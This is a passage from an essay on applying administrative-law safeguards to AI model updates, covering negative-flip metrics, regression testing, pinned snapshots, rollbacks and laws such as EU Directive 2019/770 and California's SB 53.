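Evidence about how updates affect developers is mostly indirect. The formatting errors in the 2023 tests of GPT-4 and OpenAI's migration advice show that an update can break existing software, but they don't show how many developers had to repair theirs or what the repairs cost. The potential scale is large, since OpenAI reported that earlier in 2026 its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens, or pieces of text, every minute.

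A developer's loss is easier to verify than a companion user's. A company can run its old prompts on the new model and count the failures and the hours of repair work. It can also reduce the risk by using a fixed snapshot, if the provider offers one. Developers who built on the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT did not have that option. Wu reports that OpenAI withdrew that version's alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", from the API on February 17, 2026. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to offer that version's improvements in a dated model, but its newest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o was still from November 2024.

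### Which losses resemble the ones courts protect

Bridgens describes reliance interests as the capital that private parties invest because of a legal regime, and complains that the Supreme Court has never clearly explained how to weigh them. By that definition, a developer who spent months adapting software to a model has a strong claim, while the manager who stopped checking the inbox at weekends has a weak one, because she invested almost nothing and could easily start checking again.

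In *Turning Square Corners*, Vester sorts the people an agency affects into three groups: regulated parties, who must obey its rules; benefit recipients, who get something directly from it; and regulatory beneficiaries, who gain indirectly from how it treats others. For decades, courts paid the most attention to regulated parties that had invested money. In *Regents*, the DACA case, the Supreme Court also expected the government to consider the families, employers and communities of DACA participants. Vester argues that the Court had never before required an agency to acknowledge such indirect reliance, and welcomes the change. Damon-Feng thinks lower courts have read the case too broadly, and would confine reliance claims to people with a right, status or benefit from the agency.

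In Vester's view, the caretaker matters even though he isn't the provider's customer, because he gains from how the assistant treats the office's instructions and so resembles a regulatory beneficiary. In Damon-Feng's view, he would have no claim. Vester's approach suits AI updates better, because a misreading often harms someone other than the person who chose the assistant. A provider can't identify every caretaker, but it can reasonably consider the kinds of people who depend on common uses, such as those who send warnings by email.

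Companion users fit the legal categories least well. They have invested time and feelings rather than capital, although some paid for subscriptions. *Regents* shows that courts can consider disruption to people's lives as well as lost investments, but protection from deportation matters far more than preserving a chatbot's manner. The stronger argument for considering companion users is that the provider invited their reliance. Replika advertised a companion that was "Always here to listen and talk", and a company that makes such a promise can't fairly dismiss users' belief in it as their own mistake.

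Users' reliance on a model doesn't give them a right to keep it. OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and a model's tendency to encourage dependence may be a good reason to change it. The provider can still change a model when users are strongly attached to it, but their attachment is a reason to avoid doing so suddenly. The reasoning in *Regents* was similar. The government could end DACA, but it should have considered options such as a longer renewal period or later end dates.

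By that standard, OpenAI handled the retirement of GPT-4o much better in 2026 than in 2025, when it learned how people used the model only after removing it. In 2026, it acknowledged the loss, gave reasons and described what it had done to make newer models acceptable replacements. Its weakest argument was the usage figure, because a small number of users can each depend heavily on a model. It also gave individuals fifteen days while some organisations had until April, and didn't explain the difference on its help page.

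### Can users rely on a service that reserves the right to change?

Every provider whose contracts Facchini reviewed reserved the right to change or discontinue its service. A provider can therefore argue that no reasonable customer would count on a model staying the same. The customer accepted the risk, and the price presumably reflects it. The Supreme Court treated the manufacturers' expectations in *Wages* similarly.

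*Regents* supports the opposite answer. The memorandum that created DACA said that it conferred no substantive rights, and it offered protection for only two years at a time. The Court accepted that these limits might weaken participants' reliance, but held that the government still had to consider it. Similarly, a clause that permits change may weaken customers' reliance without excusing the provider from considering it, particularly when customers can't find a provider without such a clause.

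The second answer is better for ordinary updates, although the first is right about what customers can demand. The clause means customers can't insist on keeping a particular model indefinitely, but they can still reasonably expect a warning before a known change, especially from a company that encourages people to build standing instructions around its product. How much anyone should rely on a model also depends on the stakes. An office can reasonably stop checking the newsletters an assistant sorts, but if the assistant handles fire warnings, the office should keep another way to receive them.

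## Which legal safeguards carry over

An agency that changes a rule may have to consider what people stand to lose, warn them, acknowledge the change, give reasons, allow time to adjust, treat like cases alike and invite public comment. A court may also set the change aside. Some of these safeguards come from the change-in-position doctrine and others from rulemaking procedure. How well each one suits AI updates depends largely on whether it presupposes that somebody meant to change a position, had a mandate to change it or kept a record of the old one.

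### Advance notice and urgent fixes

Advance notice gives people time to prepare for a change or object to it. A provider can give notice without an electoral mandate and without knowing how an update will affect the model's handling of the word "urgent". The nearest AI equivalent is a dated announcement that names the old and new snapshots and lets customers try the new one before the switch. But an office that learns on June 1 that a new version will arrive on July 1 still won't know how the update will affect the handling of the caretaker's messages unless somebody tests them.

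Providers can fairly object that some changes can't wait. If attackers have found a way to make email assistants forward private messages, giving a month's notice before fixing the flaw would leave users exposed for that month. Federal agencies have a "good cause" exception for such cases, which lets them skip notice and comment if they explain why. A provider could likewise release a security fix at once and publish the notice afterwards. The exception should cover only the fix, not a retrained model released the same day.

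At least for filters, it is practical to release some updates quickly and check others for longer. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system for blocking attacks on language models. The system releases signatures, which match known attacks, as soon as they are ready. Its machine-learning detectors go through longer checks because a new one can unexpectedly change what the filter catches. Several versions run side by side, so engineers can move customers over gradually and switch back immediately.

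### Acknowledging a change and giving reasons

The duty to acknowledge a change stops an institution from abandoning a position without admitting it. This safeguard depends on intention more than any other. If regulators copied it literally, providers would have to admit to changes they may not know about. A record of measured differences would serve the same purpose. It would state which version replaced which, when, and how their outputs differed when staff gave both the same inputs.

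Facchini also proposes that every API response identify the model version that produced it. The office could then tell whether the caretaker's messages started going missing before or after a switch. A version label wouldn't reveal changes to routing or filtering, though, unless the provider also numbered the versions of those components. And a provider can acknowledge only the effects it has measured.

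Reasons let other people judge a decision and hold the decision-maker to it. They depend on a record made at the time of the decision, and there can be a reason for a particular new reading only if somebody chose that reading. The nearest AI equivalent is a release note in which the provider states the update's aim, the losses found in testing and why it accepted them.

The main weakness, as in the census case, is that a plausible reason may be false. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that if courts required government agencies to explain AI outputs in the traditional way, the explanations might not reflect what produced the outputs. He would rather have auditors test how the system behaves.

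### Comparing two versions automatically

Testers who know what should stay constant can use metamorphic testing, in which they change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answer. For example, moving the mention of the leak from the first sentence of the caretaker's email to the last shouldn't change whether the assistant forwards the email. The testers don't need to know the right answer for every message, only that the two answers should match.

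In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) applied ten such alterations to four versions of a text classifier, a program that sorts text into fixed categories. They found 16 regressions across three updates, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. These faults could appear even when overall scores stayed level. An assistant that writes free text and takes actions is harder to test this way, because two differently worded answers may be equally good.

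Testers can use a language model to find changes that nobody thought to look for, as in the Gemini comparison that revealed the extra tables. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports that this works about as well as comparing internal features and usually produces more abstract descriptions. A description such as "the new version relies on explicit labels" would help an office more than a list of words that the new version uses more often.

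Testers can also sort their tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) tried this by hand on several Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, while tasks that required JSON, a strict data format, varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4's code for one function passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper treats this as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change, but a single failure on a repeated request could easily be ordinary variation.

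### Like cases and negative flips

Agencies are supposed to treat like cases alike, so that people can predict decisions and officials can't favour one person over another. This safeguard doesn't depend on intention or mandate, since an unexplained difference is equally unfair whether or not anyone planned it. It requires a record of the institution's earlier decisions.

For an AI model, the nearest measure is the negative-flip rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem, defines it as

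negative-flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all cases).

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right. The new version gets 75 of those right, plus 10 of the 20 that the old version got wrong. Accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, but 5 percent of cases have gone from right to wrong. This negative-flip rate can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures, which are compatible with any rate from 0 to 15 percent. If the two versions made their errors independently, the expected rate would be 0.80 × 0.15, or 12 percent.

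The definition matters if a contract or regulator sets a limit on the rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases the old version got right instead of by all cases, which in the example would give 5 ÷ 80, or 6.25 percent. A limit of 6 percent would forbid the update under that definition but permit it if the rate were calculated over all cases.

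Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found that real upgrades brought both gains and losses. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions covering specialist knowledge, difficult mathematics and instruction following, asking each question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 1.9 to 7.3 points on all three sets of questions, but performance became reliably worse on 5.0 to 8.3 percent of the questions.

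Chance is unlikely to explain the losses, because the same procedure found no reliable changes when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times. But they chose question sets on which the models scored neither very high nor very low, so the losses would probably be smaller on easy, routine work.

Xu and Wu's data also show why a limit on negative flips needs repeated runs. When they picked one answer per version at random, 175 comparisons appeared to flip from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were reliable losses. Another 115 reliable losses did not show up in the single answers. A provider could therefore pass or fail a one-run test largely by luck.

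The size of the measured change also depends on how strict the marking is. The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small formatting differences. Software that needs an exact format would break after this upgrade, while a person reading the answers might notice nothing.

A provider could also game any fixed test. If it has to keep flips low on a published set of questions, it could train its model on those questions and let other behaviour drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones, but accept that neither would eliminate the problem.

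### Training a new version to keep old answers

Providers can try to prevent negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) recounts that Xie and colleagues expressed the aim as a constrained problem. In simplified form, it is to

minimise L(θ) subject to NFR(θ) ≤ c,

where θ stands for the new model's weights, L for its training error, NFR for its negative-flip rate and c for the highest rate the developer will accept. This resembles a legal limit, and a contract could specify c. But Xie and colleagues then replaced the limit with a term that encourages the new model to imitate the old one. That discourages flips without guaranteeing that they stay below c.

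Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. Developers often fit a general model to a particular task with a small add-on called an adapter, which they have to retrain when the general model changes. Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter to make the new version more compatible with the old. They trained it to imitate the new version where it already predicted the right next piece of text, and the old version elsewhere. This reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

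*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that have to learn new categories without losing old ones. Its method gives the new categories an artificial advantage during training, which forces the classifier to separate the old categories more clearly. It also trains the classifier to imitate correct answers from both the old model and a newly trained one.

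On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this lowered the negative-flip rate from 9.15 to 6.09 percent, while the overall error rate stayed at about 33 percent. A variant of the method lowered the negative-flip rate slightly further, to 6.02 percent, but raised the overall error rate from 32.9 to 34.1 percent. It is unknown whether a large AI assistant would face the same trade-off.

Another approach lets the model change and adapts the prompts to it. *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its earlier prompts after each update, using the old model's responses as the target. The system learned these prompts in training, so the method may not work for prompts that people write in English, and it requires access to the old model.

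Compatibility can preserve faults as well as good behaviour. If the old assistant forwarded phishing emails, a new version trained to imitate it might forward them too. A limit on negative flips avoids part of this problem because it protects only answers the old version got right. Echterhoff and colleagues also favour consistency where both versions are wrong, since people learn to work around familiar mistakes. That makes sense for a harmless habit, such as forwarding every invoice from the stationery supplier, but not for a dangerous one. For a word like "urgent", someone must also decide which old answers were right, and the office can do that better than the provider.

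### Reliance and users' saved cases

The duty to consider reliance requires a decision-maker to weigh what people will lose. It applies to both accidental and deliberate changes, and a private company can fulfill it without a mandate. But it requires information about how people use the model, which the provider often lacks. Customers can supply some of that information by saving examples of work they depend on and running them on each new version.

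*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio does this. Staff run saved tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat the process until every test passes. Then they check the application's current workload, and any new failure becomes another saved test. Tursio reports that its first migration took a couple of months and that this method reduces the time to a couple of weeks. These are the company's own figures, without an independent comparison.

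The saved test cases should include past failures as well as ordinary work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change, and checking whether answers break a rule instead of whether their wording has changed. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a prompt as a specification that a newer model may interpret differently, and warns that one request may pass through several prompts. An application might check the request for safety, classify it, rewrite it, answer it and format the result, so its owner would have to retest all five steps.

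The work falls mostly on customers. *ReLoRA* (2026) makes this point about companies that retrain their adapters after every update, and suggests that providers publish technical data to make the work easier. A small office could manage the computing, since running 400 messages five times on each of two versions takes 4,000 short requests. Someone must also decide which messages were urgent, and that would take 100 minutes at 15 seconds each. An office might reasonably do this twice a year but not every week, so frequent updates make this safeguard less realistic.

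Saved cases are harder to game than public tests if the provider never sees them. Their main weakness is that they leave out people who have no cases to save. The caretaker's messages, for example, count only if the office thinks to include them.

### Transition periods and pinned snapshots

A transition period gives people time to adjust, whatever the reason for the change. It depends only on the old version remaining available, not on intention or mandate. The AI equivalent is a pinned snapshot, which a customer selects instead of an alias.

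Four of the six companies whose documents Facchini reviewed offer pinned names. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind a pinned name will stay the same, and it may still change the systems around the model. A new filter could therefore block the caretaker's message.

Pinned snapshots also expire. According to *AI Assurance*, providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release. Customers can sometimes keep a model longer through another company. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10.

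Providers have good reasons not to keep every version indefinitely. Old models take up computing capacity that newer ones could use, and they may have known faults. A fixed overlap between versions would address much of this concern. For instance, a provider could offer both for three months, tell customers which faults the old one has and apply security filters to both. If a fault is too dangerous to leave in service and filters can't contain it, the provider should be able to withdraw the old version immediately and explain why.

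### Public comment

Comment periods bring in facts that an agency lacks and give affected people a say. The second purpose is closely tied to the agency's mandate, since a private company doesn't owe the public a hearing in the same way. But an AI provider needs information just as much as an agency does. Before release, it could let customers preview the new version and submit cases that the model handles badly, then publish its response to common complaints.

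Its main weakness is that respondents may not be typical, and the provider may be free to ignore them. Volume is another problem. Caputo reports that AI-generated comments are already flooding federal rulemakings. A provider can handle the volume more easily if it asks for test cases instead of opinions, because its staff can run a submitted case on both versions, whoever wrote it.

### Outside review and rollback

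Review by a body that can set a change aside makes the other safeguards enforceable. It doesn't depend on intention, but the body needs legal authority and a record to examine. The nearest technical equivalent to setting a change aside is a rollback, which providers already carry out on their own decision and which a court or regulator could in principle require. But no outside body routinely reviews ordinary updates to AI models, so this is the safeguard that AI users most clearly lack.

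*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance. Besides loading an old file, the operator may have to restore old settings, tool versions and routing, and convert any stored memories that the new version has changed. Some actions can't be reversed, so the operator should identify them before release and control them more tightly.

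Releasing an update in stages makes a rollback less disruptive. For changes to prompts, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5 to 10 percent of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back if results get worse. This would catch frequent faults, but a rarer one, such as a missed warning about a fuse box, might not occur in two days. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) reports a small, successful rollback in which its system added 17 training examples to fix a classifier's two remaining errors, then restored the previous version after accuracy fell from 99.3 to 98.5 percent.

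Reverting an update can also do more harm than the update did. In the earlier example, returning from 85 to 80 percent accuracy would repair the 5 cases that had become wrong but break the 10 that the update had fixed. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that, in models that judge whether search results are relevant, reverting a successful upgrade could cause many more regressions than the upgrade had.

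A provider might avoid that choice by sending only risky requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu studied small open models to look for signals that would identify these requests, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' predictions. No signal worked best for every task and update, so they present the idea only as a proof of concept. The provider would also have to keep both versions running.

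Caputo considers a similar problem for courts when an agency has used a faulty AI system to decide millions of benefit claims. Cancelling every decision could harm people whose claims the agency decided correctly. He suggests that a court could often leave the decisions in place while the agency corrects the system, or order the agency to repair a specific fault. Cancellation might still be necessary if the AI had systematically denied benefits to eligible people.

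| Safeguard | Purpose | What it depends on | Nearest AI form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Time to prepare or object | A planned release, not intention or mandate | Dated announcement with a preview | Doesn't reveal unknown effects |
| Acknowledgement | Prevents silent reversals | Intention, unless measurements replace it | Version labels and measured differences | Covers only what the provider tested |
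| Reasons | Lets others judge the decision | A record from the time, and intention if the reason is for a specific reading | Release note with aims and accepted losses | A plausible reason may be false |
| Consideration of reliance | Weighs what people lose | A record of use | Tests on users' saved cases | Leaves out people without saved cases |
| Transition period | Time to adjust | An old version that still works | Pinned snapshot | Cost, and old faults remain |
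| Like treatment | Predictability and fairness | A record of earlier answers | Limit on negative flips | Somebody must decide which old answers were right |
| Public comment | Information and a public say | Mandate, for the public say | Preview with submitted test cases | Respondents may be untypical or ignored |
| Outside review | Enforces the other safeguards | Legal authority and a record | Rollback that an outside body can order | No such body for ordinary updates |

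### Existing rules that don't presuppose a reversal

Some laws regulate changes to products whether or not anyone has reversed a position. Article 19 of the European Union's Directive 2019/770, which has applied since January 2022, covers digital services that businesses supply to consumers over time. If a change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service in line with the contract, the contract must permit the change and give a valid reason for it. The business must also explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the consumer.

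If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the business must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The consumer loses that right if the business lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and it still meets the contract's requirements. The directive therefore gives businesses a reason to offer something like a pinned snapshot. The conditions don't apply to updates needed to keep the service in line with the contract, including security updates, so businesses can still make urgent fixes.

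Article 19 would suit accidental changes well, since the consumer's right to leave depends on the change's effect. But a business can't describe an effect it hasn't noticed, and the consumer's 30 days to leave may run out before they discover it. The directive also covers only consumers, so the office with the email assistant would normally fall outside it.

The FDA, which the vaping companies sued in *Wages*, takes a different approach to medical devices and can approve changes to them in advance. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can seek approval for a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan can make those changes without a new application.

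The regulator therefore examines the tests before anyone knows the results. An email assistant isn't a medical device, but its provider could adopt a similar plan and commit to releasing a retrained model only if it misses no more than 1 percent of emergencies in a protected test set. The provider would withhold an update that failed, whether or not the failure was intentional. This approach suits products with a defined purpose. Writing such a plan for a general-purpose model would be much harder because nobody can list all the instructions it will have to interpret.

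California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

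SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". The largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which leaves much of the judgement to them. A new treatment of "urgent" would probably not qualify, since the law is mainly about catastrophic risk. The law's closest match to the change-in-position doctrine is its rule on changes to the frameworks. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give reasons for changing a model.

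### Which updates should trigger a duty?

Terms such as "substantial modification" need a test. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability:** the provider must evaluate the model again if its benchmark results or refusals change beyond a threshold, or if it gains a dangerous capability.
- **Drift:** the provider must update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change beyond a threshold.
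- **Component:** the provider must log and disclose any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, routing or tools within a set period.

Abraham and Bucknall don't settle where the thresholds should lie. The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider knows when it has edited a system prompt. If a new line in that prompt made the assistant look for the word "urgent", the provider would have to disclose the edit even if it didn't know the line had that effect.

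A provider could retrain the model without setting off any of the three triggers. The component list covers the parts of the system around the model but omits the weights. The assistant would gain no dangerous capability. Its average answers might hardly change, so the drift trigger would work only if the fixed set contained enough borderline emails. To close this gap, the provider should also have to log every change to the weights, even when its tests find no effect.

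Caputo's proposals concern agencies' own use of AI, for example to assess disability claims, so they rest on public duties that private providers don't have. Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" as part of its official record. It would describe the system's role, data, test results, known failures, monitoring and responsible officials, and include a log of changes. Agencies would document high-stakes systems in more detail than minor ones.

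An agency that made a "material" change to a model would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected impact. Caputo would judge materiality by whether the update changes outcomes, the factors behind them, the groups they affect or the system's basic design. Considering the factors is especially useful. When the office's assistant began to look for a keyword instead of judging danger, the share of messages it forwarded rose only modestly, so looking at that share alone could understate the change.

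Caputo describes these duties as lighter than full notice and comment. But he argues that if an update materially alters the standard an agency applies, the agency has in effect amended its rule and should follow the existing procedure for amendments. It isn't entirely clear which material updates would need the full procedure.

Under his third proposal, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system and obtained independent verification. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed. Auditors could come from the agency itself, its inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

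A version of this presumption could help with private providers, who otherwise have an incentive to test less so that they have less to report. A regulator could treat a provider more leniently over an unforeseen side effect if the provider had compared the versions, published the results and kept the old snapshot available. The leniency should end once customers report the problem, so that the provider can't keep using the audit as an excuse.

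### Forwarding urgent messages under these safeguards

Suppose the provider announces on June 1 that it will replace the assistant's model on July 1 and offers both versions until then. The office runs its 400 saved messages through each and finds the same 128 changes as before. The new version wrongly forwards 80 advertisements and misses 48 emergencies. The old version handled all 128 messages correctly, so the negative-flip rate is 128 ÷ 400, or 32 percent.

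The office adds a sentence that defines urgency by danger instead of wording and runs the messages again. If the new version now forwards all but three of the emergencies, the office can revise the instruction further or pin the old snapshot until the transition period ends. It also sends the three failures to the provider, whose staff can check whether other customers' assistants miss similar messages and decide whether to correct the model before July 1.

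If the provider had instead switched the alias to the new model overnight, the office might have discovered the new reading only after a fire in the stairwell. A rollback could restore the old reading within a day, but it couldn't undo the damage. Testing before the switch therefore protects the office better than any later remedy.
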